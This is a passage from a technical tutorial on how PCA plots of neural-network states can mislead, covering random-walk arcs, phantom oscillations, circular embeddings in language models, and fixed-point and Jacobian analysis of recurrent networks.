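For a long walk and small k, 2 − 2cos(πk/n) is close to (πk/n)², so λₖ is about n²/(π²k²). The eigenvalues add up to (n² − 1)/6. Dividing one by the other gives the explained variance of PC k:

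6 / (π²k²)

PC1 therefore has 60.8 per cent of the variance, the first two components together have 76.0 per cent, the first three have 82.7 per cent, and the first twelve have just over 95 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the sum of the eigenvalues as n(n + 1)/2, which is the total before centring and about three times the correct, centred total. Their final formula is still correct because they rescale the shares to add up to 1.

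These percentages show that explained variance is weak evidence of simple dynamics. A walk that takes 1,000 steps in 1,000 unrelated directions still has three quarters of its variance in a plane. For an infinitely long walk, the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions, is 1 / Σ(6/π²k²)² = 2.5.

This result applies to a single trajectory. If 1,000 separate walks go into one state matrix, each walk varies along its own directions, and no component can capture much of the total variance. The result does not explain the high percentage that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, because they pooled the states from many reviews.

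### Lissajous curves

For a random walk, the scores on PC1 follow half a cycle of a cosine, those on PC2 a full cycle, those on PC3 one and a half cycles, and so on. Their amplitudes fall in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3. Plotting any two components against each other therefore gives a Lissajous curve, which is the curve traced by two sinusoids of different frequency.

For PC1 against PC2, the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 makes the curve a parabola, with its turning point halfway through the run. PC1 against PC3 gives an S-shaped cubic. PC2 against PC3 is the most misleading pair. Its curve starts at one side, passes through a point a sixth of the way through the run, loops once round the centre, and crosses its own path at that point five sixths of the way through. An analyst who leaves out PC1 because it shows only slow progress would see the state circle a centre.

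Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its projections were almost indistinguishable from the predicted curves. The result doesn't require normally distributed steps or equal variance in every direction, as long as the steps can spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. With fewer dimensions, the curves are rougher. A five-dimensional walk still looks random when projected onto its first two components. A 250-step walk in 25 dimensions begins to show the arc, and the arc is clear in 100 or 500 dimensions.

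### Plots from layer to layer

A transformer's residual stream can produce this curve because each layer adds a vector to the running total and there are many more units than layers. If the 12 updates in GPT-2 Small had equal length and were at right angles to each other, PC1 would explain 61 per cent of the variance. PC2 would explain 16 per cent and have a turning point at the middle layer.

Unrelated updates produce the same plots, so such plots are not evidence that a model has one behaviour that develops steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. Analysts have interpreted them this way, and a model may well contain both behaviours.

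A plot can also match a random walk when the layers are doing useful work. The network with three units keeps an exact count of its steps and produces the curve perfectly. A model in which every layer computes something new and writes the result in an unused direction would produce it too. In both cases, successive updates are about equally large and point in unrelated directions.

Repeating the analysis with other prompts only partly helps. Axes fitted to one random walk capture almost none of the variance in another, independent walk, so a curve that reappears on the same axes shows that the runs are not independent random walks. But a transformer applies the same layers to every prompt, so if each layer's average update has its own direction, the arc will reappear on the same axes for all prompts. The arc is then a stable property of the model, although its peak on PC2 still doesn't correspond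 to anything that rises and falls.

### Drift, momentum and a pull to the origin

Real trajectories are not pure random walks, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein consider three ways in which they can differ.

The first is drift, a small constant vector added to every step. PC1 then mostly follows the direction of the drift. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of a tenth of the step length raises PC1's share of the variance from 61 to about 93 per cent. This drift is hard to notice in individual steps, because the cosine between successive steps still averages only about 0.01. PC2 keeps the same cosine curve as before, so the plot is still an arc, but longer and shallower. The arms also bend outwards, because the state now moves along PC1 at a constant speed instead of slowing near the ends.

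In a random walk with momentum, each step is a fraction γ of the previous step plus a new random part. This increases the share of variance in the first components. For γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the formula for such a walk gives PC1 about 75 per cent of the variance. The effect disappears in very long walks, where the share of the kth component returns to 6/(π²k²).

A pull to the origin changes the picture most. The update becomes

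x(t) = (1 − α)x(t−1) + ξ(t)

so the state loses a fraction α of its value at every step. A recurrent network that leaks or gradually forgets its past states has a similar pull. At first the state moves away from the origin as in an ordinary walk. After roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps the pull balances the random steps, and the state wanders at a nearly constant distance from the origin. For α = 0.01 and steps of length 1, this takes about 50 steps and the distance is about 7. If the run lasts 1,000 steps, PC1's share is only about 20 per cent. In simulations of the same length, α = 0.0001 gave curves almost identical to those of a free walk, and α = 0.1 made them unrecognisable.

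The strength of the pull can also differ between directions. After enough steps, the directions with the weakest pull dominate the PCA, even if there are few of them. In a network driven by noisy input, the largest components may therefore simply be the directions in which the effects of past input fade most slowly.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these models with the weights of real networks during training. For ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, they used a random projection to reduce the weights to 30,000 dimensions, then ran PCA on 1,500 successive training steps. The plots from the middle of training looked almost the same as those of a random walk. The main differences were that PC1 had more variance and the arms of the parabola turned slightly outwards, as expected for a walk with drift. The weights of a much simpler linear classifier behaved more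 like a walk with a pull to the origin. Training reduced the error of both models, so their paths were not aimless, but an arc in the first two components could not have shown that.

### Smoothness and shifts

The cosines don't depend on the details of the random walk. If the similarity between the states at two moments depends only on how far apart the moments are, each row of the Gram matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. For long runs, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are approximately sinusoids. If the states also change smoothly, the slow sinusoids have the most variance and become the first components.

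Shinn named the result "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper. Dyer and Kording, in their commentary on it, describe two properties of data that cause them, smoothness and shifts, either of which can occur in time or in space. They point out that the spatial version was already known in vision research, where PCA of natural images gives wave-like components even if the images contain no waves, because neighbouring parts of an image tend to be similar.

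Shifts work differently. Suppose a signal is a single bump, g(t), which arrives a little early in some trials and a little late in others. For a small delay δ,

g(t − δ) ≈ g(t) − δ g′(t)

When every trial contains the same bump, g(t), at a slightly different delay, the average over trials is close to g(t). After centring, each trial is therefore roughly a multiple of the slope g′(t). The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so PC1 looks like one cycle of an oscillation, although no trial oscillates. PC2 is close to the second derivative, which has one more change of direction. For a bell-shaped bump whose delays have a standard deviation of a fifth of its width, PC1 explains about 97 per cent of the variance.

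Larger shifts produce full sets of waves. Konstantin (2012) shifted 1,000 copies of a single random vector by random amounts, and the main components were nearly perfect sine and cosine waves. If each copy wraps round at the ends and all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, whatever the original vector was. Sine and cosine waves of the same frequency then have equal variance. If we order the copies by shift, their scores on such a pair trace a circle. A travelling wave of neural activity is also a series of shifted copies, which is one reason jPCA finds rotation in it.

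*How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae* (2020) may show this effect in real recordings. The study compares two versions of PCA on three-second windows of brain activity. In the version that averages signals before the analysis, components 3 and 4 looked like sinusoids. The study attributes them to small time offsets between two underlying signals, and relies on the other version instead. It kept the first two components, a ramp in areas associated with preparing movement and a decline near visual areas, partly because both versions produced them. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the signals are smooth in both versions, and smooth data also produce a first component that rises or falls steadily.

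### How to recognise the pattern

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. In a free random walk, PC k completes k/2 cycles. A first component that completes seven cycles during a run would not fit this pattern.

Repeating the PCA on a shorter window helps distinguish real oscillations from phantom ones. The period of a phantom oscillation scales with the window length. If PC1 shows half a cycle over 200 steps, a new PCA of the first 100 steps will show half a cycle over those 100. A real oscillation keeps the same period in steps, so the shorter window contains fewer cycles. The column shuffling in parallel analysis does not help identify phantom oscillations, because it destroys the smoothness that causes them. A later section covers null models that preserve this smoothness.

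*From Neurons to Neutrons* uses the signature to defend its own plots. Networks were trained on nuclear physics data, and the vectors that one of them learned for different numbers of protons were plotted on the first two components. The plot shows a periodic pattern and a split between even and odd numbers. The split is more convincing evidence than the periodic pattern, which would be harder to distinguish from an artefact on its own. Smoothness puts neighbouring numbers close together, but the split separates every number from both of its neighbours, which is the fastest possible variation along the sequence.

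### When a turning point is real

A curve that looks like a random walk can still have a turning point that marks a real event. Suppose a run of 100 steps has three stages. The state stays at (0, 0) for 20 steps, at (1, 0) for another 20 and at (1, 1) for the remaining 60. PCA gives these scores:

| Stage | Steps | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–20 | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| B | 21–40 | −0.37 | 0.51 |
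| C | 41–100 | 0.44 | −0.07 |

The state moves steadily along PC1 and peaks on PC2 in stage B, so the plot resembles the arc of a random walk turned upside down. The peak marks the middle stage and comes before the midpoint of the run. A random walk of 100 steps would turn at step 50, but by then this run is already in stage C.

One conjecture is that when a process develops in stages, PC1 measures how far it has developed instead of how much time has passed. The extreme of PC2 would then fall at the midpoint of development, even if that comes early or late in the run, and later components would divide the process into smaller parts. The conjecture seems to fit several systems, but the argument for it is incomplete. A PC2 extreme away from the middle of the run also isn't enough to establish stages. A random walk whose steps gradually shrink has an early extreme too, because most of its movement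 happens near the start.

Independent measurements are therefore the best evidence that a turning point is real. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* warns that a turning point in a plot of training is not necessarily meaningful. It treats its own turning points as real only because they agree with changes in the networks' error on a different kind of input. The PCA used predictions on the ordinary inputs, so the two measurements come from different data, although both describe the same networks.

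The example in ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* is less independent. A small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 first memorises the training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. The analysis records the network's errors on a fixed set of held-out examples at each checkpoint and runs PCA on these lists of errors. The path changes direction exactly when the average held-out error drops. This drop is certainly a real event, but the agreement is almost guaranteed because both the plot and the average are computed from errors on held-out examples. The example shows that a sharp turn can reflect a real change, but it doesn't help decide whether an ambiguous turn does.

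### Circles and ripples in language models

The same mathematics explains some well-known shapes in language models. On their first two components, the vectors for the months form a circle, and those for historical years form an open curve. With more components, the curve has additional bends, which researchers call ripples. These points are ordered by date rather than by step in a run, but the mathematics still applies because the Gram matrix doesn't depend on what the rows represent.

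Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from the frequencies with which words occur together. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these frequencies. If Pᵢ is the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, the relevant quantity is approximately

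Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

An entry of the matrix M is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work showed that the components of the learned vectors are eigenvectors of M, so M has the same role here as the Gram matrix had for the random walk.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between words i and j along some scale. For example, January and February occur together about as often as July and August. Because the calendar wraps round, the eigenvectors are exact sines and cosines, in pairs with equal variance. The first pair places the months on a circle, and the second on a smaller circle that they go round twice.

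History does not wrap round, so years form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in both cases, as exp(−|Δx|/σ). This is also how the similarity between states falls off in a random walk with a pull to the origin. The amplitude of a component with frequency k is then

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

If σ is large, the variance falls as 1/k², as in a free random walk. The first circle of months would then have about 61 per cent of the variance, the same share as PC1 of the walk, but split equally between two components. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle or an open curve, and faster waves appear as ripples in later components. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve.

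These predictions closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models. The theory strictly covers only the word vectors. Language models also use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

Karkada and colleagues also removed all statistics on how often two months occur together, then trained 1,000-dimensional word vectors with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, apart from the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The model can learn this order from how the months relate to other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence that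 the circle reflects the time of year and not just a smooth set of twelve points.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. In vectors learned from a corpus of 17 million words, successive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. After the predictions were rotated to fit, the average cosine between predicted and learned vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The shuffled figure is the right baseline because the rotation can improve the fit even for meaningless labels.

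They also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. How often two chords occur together depends mainly on their musical relation and hardly changes when both move to another key. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for the major chords and one for the minor, and the learned vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. For a transformer trained on chord sequences, the average was 0.91. However, the prediction for the transformer came from similarities between its own internal states, so the match confirms that the states have the symmetry but not that the statistics of the music caused it.

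### Shapes that carry information

A curve can carry information even when smoothness or symmetry explains why it appears. In a long random walk, PC1 follows half a cycle of a cosine, which is nearly a straight line, so a linear fit to the PC1 scores explains 98.6 per cent of the variance in elapsed time. The walk has no mechanism for tracking time, but anyone who knows the PC1 axis can estimate elapsed time from it, and a network could do the same.

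Karkada and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. A linear probe can recover a word's position on the underlying scale, such as the date of a year, by adding up sinusoids of different frequencies. Each further component adds a higher-frequency sinusoid and makes the estimate more precise. Models sometimes use these shapes themselves, and Karkada and colleagues cite work in which a language model relies on a curved representation to determine when to start a new line of text.

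Why the shape is there is a separate question from what the network does with it. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, answer the second question for a very small model that reads sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and reports the largest number so far at every position. It represents each number as a learned vector of 128 entries. A single attention layer compares the vectors by their dot products and retrieves the one with the highest score, and a readout then identifies the number. The model is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

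On the first three components, the 1,000 vectors form a long curve. PC1 explains 70 per cent of the variance, and the scores on it increase almost steadily with the number. To see what each part of the curve contributes, Hindupur and colleagues split the vector of number i into its position aᵢ along PC1 and a remainder rᵢ at right angles to it. Suppose the current number is q, the largest so far is m and another earlier number is k. The attention score of m exceeds that of k by an amount proportional to

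a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k)

If the first term is larger in magnitude than the second, PC1 alone determines which number wins, but the readout needs the remainder to identify that number. If all the vectors lay on one ray from the origin, multiplying them by the readout weights would give outputs of different sizes, but the same output would always be largest, so the readout would give the same answer for every number.

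Interventions confirmed this division of labour. The researchers took the vector of one number in a sequence and replaced either its PC1 part or its remainder with that of a larger number. They then measured how often the model treated the altered number as larger in comparisons, and how often it reported the new number as the answer:

| Part replaced | Treated as larger | Reported as the new number |
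|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 40% | under 1% |
| Remainder | under 3% | 92% |

Replacing the whole vector changed both almost every time. The figure for PC1 was only 40 per cent, mainly because the model separates close numbers less cleanly. Replacing the part along PC2 had neither effect, but this doesn't show that PC2 is irrelevant, because the change was much smaller, averaging 2.2 compared with 12.5 for PC1.

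The remainder is therefore essential, but its curved shape may not be. Hindupur and colleagues show that vectors of the form (aᵢ, 1), which lie on a straight line that misses the origin, would be enough for both tasks. If the readout weights for number j are (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²), the output for j is

2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

which is largest when j = i. They also trained a version whose readout could have identified numbers on a single ray, and a similar curve appeared anyway. The curve fits an approximate translation symmetry, in which the similarity of two remainders depends mostly on the distance between the numbers.

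The source of this symmetry is still unknown. Word co-occurrence can't explain it, because the researchers drew every number in the sequences independently, so neighbouring numbers appear together no more often than distant ones. The symmetry may come from the task, which requires treating close numbers similarly.

Information can also be easy to read from a direction other than the one the model uses in a computation. A linear probe recovered a number's value from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but the cosine between the probe's direction and PC1, which the model uses to compare numbers, was only 0.216. The probe alone would therefore show that the vectors contain each number's value, but would not identify the direction used for the comparisons.

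## From a plotted trajectory to the network's dynamics

A plotted trajectory shows the states a network passed through on particular inputs. A claim about the network's dynamics also covers what the network would do from nearby states or if the input stopped. To support such a claim, the analyst has to study the update rule in the full state space, and can then use the plot to display the result.

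### What a projection hides about motion

Projecting two states onto a plane can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it, provided the scores keep their original scale. States that are far apart in a plot are therefore far apart in the full space, and any movement in the plot reflects movement there too. But the projection omits differences perpendicular to the plane, so states that look close may be far apart, and a state that looks still may be moving.

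With a constant input and no noise, a network's current state determines all its later states, so two runs that reach the same state follow the same path from then on. If two trajectories cross in the plot and then separate, the runs differed at the crossing in an unplotted coordinate or in their input, and their full hidden states may have been far apart.

A trajectory that seems to stop in the plot may still be moving along an axis that isn't plotted. In a network of 1,000 units, a given plane typically shows only about 4 per cent of the length of a step in a random direction. A network that Sussillo and Barak trained to store three bits has this problem, because the pulses that change its memory push the state in directions outside the first three components. The length of each step in the full space, ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖, shows whether the state has stopped.

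Analysts sometimes draw arrows in the plane to show where the state goes next from each position. Let a be the plotted scores and b the scores on all the other components. For a linear network with constant input,

a(t+1) = A a(t) + B b(t) + c

The arrows define a law of motion only if B b(t) is negligible or if a determines b. Low variance in b isn't enough, because B can amplify small differences in b (see the next section).

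For example, suppose a single plotted score follows a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + b, where b is 1 in one task and −1 in the other. From a = 0, the score moves to 1 in half the runs and to −1 in the rest. The average arrow at 0 has zero length, so 0 looks like a resting point on the plot, even though every run is moving there. The real resting points are 2 in the first task and −2 in the second.

### A helix that looks like a loop

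Suppose a state moves round a circle while slowly drifting along a third axis:

h(t) = (cos t, sin t, t/4π), with t running from 0 to 8π

The state makes four loops while drifting by 2 in total. Each circular coordinate has a variance of 0.5. The drift is spread evenly over a length of 2, so its variance is 2²/12, or about 0.33. PCA therefore puts the drift last, and a plot of the first two components shows a nearly closed loop, although the state never returns to an earlier position.

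The plotted loop doesn't quite close, because the drift and the sine have a covariance of about −0.08. This tilts PC1 by 22 degrees from the sine axis towards the drift axis. Each loop in the plot lands about 0.19 from the previous one, on a ring about 2 wide, so a little noise would hide the gap. In the full space, successive loops are 0.5 apart. The network therefore doesn't repeat a fixed cycle, even though the plot resembles one and the first two components hold 77 per cent of the variance. The third coordinate tracks the number of loops completed, and a network could use it to stop after the fourth.

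If the same motion continues for twelve turns, the drift has a variance of 3 and becomes PC1. The plot of PC1 against PC2 then shows a wave with twelve cycles and no loop. To test for a true cycle, one can compare each state with the state one turn earlier, using all the coordinates. This test also matters for the orbits in looped language models.

### Finding fixed and slow points

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak find such states by minimising a measure of how far the network moves in one step. For the update h(t+1) = F(h(t), x), it is

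q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

The quantity q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The analyst holds the input x constant, picks a starting state from the recorded trajectories, and changes the state gradually until q stops falling. The analyst must repeat this from many starting states, because each search finds at most one point.

The four-state loop from the first section shows what this adds to PCA. At h(0) = (2, 4), the next state is (7, 14), so q = ½(5² + 10²) = 62.5. At (10, 10), the centre of the loop, the update returns (10, 10), so q is zero and the network has a fixed point there, though it never reaches it. The update rule also distinguishes this network from the one without memory that produced the same four states. If we hold the input constant, this network keeps circling, while the one without memory jumps to one state and stays there.

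Minimising q finds saddles as well as stable fixed points, whereas running the network forward finds only the stable ones. A saddle attracts the state from most directions and repels it along a few. Saddles often lie on the boundary between two outcomes, so they can be essential for explaining a decision.

A search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Slow points matter because a network only has to hold information until its task ends. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires remembering two numbers. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. When left alone for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted along the sheet, but this drift hardly mattered in a normal trial, which lasted about 30 seconds.

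Researchers choose the cutoff for "slow", and *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. Some researchers also define q differently, dividing the squared step by the number of units instead of by two. With 200 units and a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, this allows steps of up to 0.0014 instead of 0.00014. A steady drift of 0.0014 per step would cover about 0.25 in 175 steps. It therefore makes sense to report how far a "fixed" point moves over a typical run.

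Networks with ReLU units allow a more exact search. Each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region in which the update is linear. As *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) explains, solving one linear equation usually gives a single candidate for each region, and the candidate counts only if it lies inside that region. The search is difficult because N units can have up to 2ᴺ patterns.

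### Reading the Jacobian

The next step is to find out what happens near each fixed point h\*. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every unit's next value with respect to every unit's current value. For a small displacement Δh = h − h\*,

Δh(t+1) ≈ J Δh(t)

Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. The time constant, 1/|ln |λ||, is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink or grow by a factor of about 2.7.

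| Eigenvalue | What happens to a displacement | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at every step | 1.4 steps |
| 0.999 | Loses 0.1 per cent per step | 1,000 steps |
| 1.1 | Grows by 10 per cent per step | 10 steps |
| i and −i | Makes a quarter turn at constant size | None |

The last row describes the four-state loop. Its Jacobian is W everywhere, and the eigenvalues of W are i and −i, so the state returns after four steps. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of its Jacobian is smaller than 1 in magnitude, and it is a saddle if some are larger and others smaller.

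J also has left eigenvectors, which determine how strongly an input excites each mode (a pattern that grows, shrinks or turns on its own). If ℓ is a left eigenvector and r is the matching ordinary, or right, eigenvector, scaled so that ℓᵀr = 1, then an input that displaces the state by u leaves a displacement of λᵏ r (ℓᵀu) in that mode after k steps. The left eigenvector therefore determines which inputs the mode retains, λ determines for how long, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which their effect appears. Neither eigenvector has to be a principal component.

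It makes sense to draw the fixed points and eigenvectors in the PC axes only after this analysis. A fixed point can still appear to lie on a trajectory that is far from it in the full space, so its distance from the plane is worth reporting.

Sussillo and Barak applied the whole procedure to a 1,000-unit network that had to hold three bits, each set by its own input pulses. They searched from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions. The plot shows the stable points and the paths between them, but the researchers needed a further experiment to show the role of the saddles. When they gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state came closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory.

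Their sine-wave generator needed a separate search for each of its 51 inputs, because its fixed points depended on the input. Each orbit had a fixed point in the middle, with two unstable directions. The rotation speed predicted from the Jacobian at that point closely matched the target frequency. This agreement wasn't guaranteed, because the orbits were far from the fixed points, so the researchers checked that the linear term of the update was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 orbits.

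### Adding up sentiment along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews. In the plot, the state started near the centre and moved towards one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. This suggested a line attractor, a line of stable fixed points along which the network can store a running total. The plot alone couldn't establish this, because a state that followed a running total supplied from outside would trace the same paths.

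The researchers tested the idea in the full state space. When they removed the input, the state almost stopped within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the readout. At a typical fixed point, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest mode would keep about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent each.

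The eigenvectors showed how words change this memory. Positive and negative words excited the slowest mode in opposite directions, and neutral words barely excited it. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points. A positive or negative word therefore moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point, and the state stays there until the next such word.

This explains most, but not all, of what the network does. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point had an error of about 10 per cent per step, and the errors accumulated over a review. The linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. The account also leaves out word order, so it doesn't explain how a network handles "not bad". For the Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that didn't use word order was 93.4 per cent accurate, compared with 95.1 per cent for the LSTM. Aitken and colleagues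 cite later work in which words such as "not" briefly move the state into an additional subspace.

### Whether the line is an attractor

A mode with a time constant of 1,000 words still decays, so the line in the sentiment network is only an approximate attractor. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that such lines need a more exact description. They object that the cutoff for slow points is subjective and that a linear approximation holds only locally. No single linear approximation can describe a region with several separate fixed points.

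Marraffa and colleagues re-examined a well-known network of 100 units that receives two signals and, depending on the context, reports the sign of one or the other. Earlier researchers had described a line attractor, but Marraffa and colleagues found a single curve that attracts nearby states. Without a signal, the state moves along this curve towards one stable fixed point, so slowly that the curve looks like a line attractor. With a signal, the curve contains two stable points, one for each answer, and an unstable point between them. The signal shifts the unstable point, and the state moves to the stable point on the same side of it as the state.

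Their one-variable model of the curve reproduces the full network's paths with errors of a few per cent. It also explains why the network chose correctly for one weak signal even though the part of the input along the curve pointed towards the wrong answer. In this case, the position of the unstable point mattered more than the direction of the input along the curve.

For a short task, a true line attractor and a slow curve make similar predictions. They differ when the delay is much longer than the network was trained for, because the line attractor would hold any value and the slow curve would lose it.

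### Shapes set by the labels

Aitken and colleagues extended the sentiment work to more classes. The triangle they found for three classes is a simplex, like a line segment or a tetrahedron. For N separate classes, the states fill a simplex with N − 1 dimensions. It has N − 1 dimensions rather than N because the network picks the class with the highest score, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its choice.

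For example, suppose each piece of evidence for the first, second or third class pushes the state by (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) or (−0.5, −0.87) respectively. After five pieces of evidence for the first class, three for the second and two for the third, the state is at (2.5, 0.87). One more piece of evidence for every class would leave it there, because the three pushes add up to zero. Two dimensions are therefore enough to store how far each class is ahead of the others.

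The plot shows the triangle, but the claim that the network stores evidence in it comes from analysing the full hidden-state space. Aitken and colleagues found a triangular sheet of approximate fixed points close to the trajectories. At these points, the Jacobian had two modes that lasted about as long as a document, both lying almost entirely in the plane of the triangle. The other modes faded within a few words. With four classes, there were three long-lasting modes.

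The number of classes doesn't always determine the shape. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, but for ratings from one to five stars the top two components held over 98 per cent of the variance, and there were two slow modes, which roughly represented how positive and how strong a word is. When the task was to decide separately whether each of two emotions was present, the fixed points filled a two-dimensional region instead of a line, and in a simplified version of the task this region was a square. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from how often each word occurred with each label, although strong regularisation (a training penalty on large weights) could reduce it.

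A network can have fewer stable fixed points than its final states have clusters, so the fixed-point search can't be skipped. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small recurrent networks to sort spoken commands, such as requests to play music or check the weather, into seven classes. The final states formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with its own readout vector. The paper suggests interpreting attractors as the centres of such regions, but searches from over 25,000 visited states found only three to five stable points, depending on the network, together with several saddles.

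This is probably because the requests are short. The network reads its answer after the last word, whereas the search describes where the state would settle if the network kept running without input. Trajectories can therefore end in a cluster where they would not stay. The arrangement of fixed points also varied here with the type and size of the network, which complicates the broader claim in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) that networks trained on the same task have the same arrangement even when their weights differ.

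### A network that jumps at random

A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics. The networks they analysed had 150 ReLU units and received 100 new random numbers at every step. Such a network could have a stable fixed point for each hidden state, with the noise occasionally moving the network from one point to another.

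In the projections, however, every run without noise converged to the same point. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit in one direction, slowing in regions that corresponded to different outputs. The convergence comes from simulating the full network, so it doesn't depend on the projection, but the orbit and its slow regions were read from the plot.

The networks may lack separate stable points partly because of their design. The published update is h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), which has no bias term. Without input, doubling a state doubles its successor, so every positive multiple of a fixed point is also a fixed point, and no choice of weights can produce an isolated stable point away from zero. By the same argument, the orbit's radius should grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, but Torre and colleagues report that it grows in proportion to the variance.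 Neither conclusion holds if the trained networks had bias terms that the equation omits.

Linearising around the single fixed point couldn't explain the switching, so the researchers studied the states along the orbit. From each one, they ran the network repeatedly with different noise and measured the average number of steps until the most likely output changed. They then divided the orbit into three kinds of region:

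| Region | Steps until the output changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | Disturbances shrink |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | Disturbances grow in a few directions |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves quickly to the next cluster |

The behaviour in the clusters and kick-zones comes from the Jacobian at the visited states. These states aren't fixed points, so the growth in a kick-zone is local and ends when the state moves on. In a separate test that supports this division, the researchers started 30 runs from the same state with different noise. Runs that began in a cluster spread out, with some leaving and others staying, while runs that began in a transition stayed close together. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little influence after that.

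In the network that imitated a model with two hidden states, Torre and colleagues traced the push to six "kick neurons", three for each direction. The inputs to these neurons were well below the ReLU threshold in the clusters and close to it in the kick-zones, where a little noise could activate the neurons. Silencing them trapped the state in its cluster, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Interfering with neurons outside the circuit left the switching intact. These interventions are much stronger evidence for the mechanism than the orbit, which a network could produce in many other ways.

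### When the fixed point moves

A trajectory can also curve because the fixed point keeps moving. The Continuous Thought Machine is an image classifier that updates 4,096 units for 50 steps and has a memory that changes at every step. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze the memory at selected steps and repeated the update until the state settled. The state settled in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, each time at a stable fixed point.

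The network never reaches its current fixed point. On average, the state was 41.4 away from it but only 5.9 away from the previous step's fixed point. The trajectory follows the path of the moving fixed points, one step behind. The rotational part of the Jacobian was no larger than that of a random matrix, so the curve alone could mislead an analyst into looking for a rotation in the update rule.

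The eigenvalues also gave an incomplete picture of the stability. Some disturbances grew about threefold in a single step, although the largest eigenvalue, typically 0.15, suggests that they would shrink at once. This can happen when a matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but it turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), and after four steps the vector's length is still about 2, up from 1 at the start. The largest singular value gives the greatest possible growth in one step, so it is worth reporting alongside the eigenvalues.

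Estimating this property from part of a network is risky. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which the estimates were too low when few neurons were observed and too high when an intermediate number were. An update rule fitted to a few component scores could have a similar problem, since the scores are also a partial view of the state.

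The plane of the curve also hides most of the differences between images. Hannagan averaged the fixed points over images to obtain a shared curve, then measured how far each class lay from it. Only 0.5 per cent of the variance of these class offsets was in the curve's leading plane, so on a plot of that plane, images of different classes would appear to follow nearly the same path. But at the fixed point of the first step, a linear classifier using 128 components could already identify the correct class, out of 50, for 82 per cent of images.

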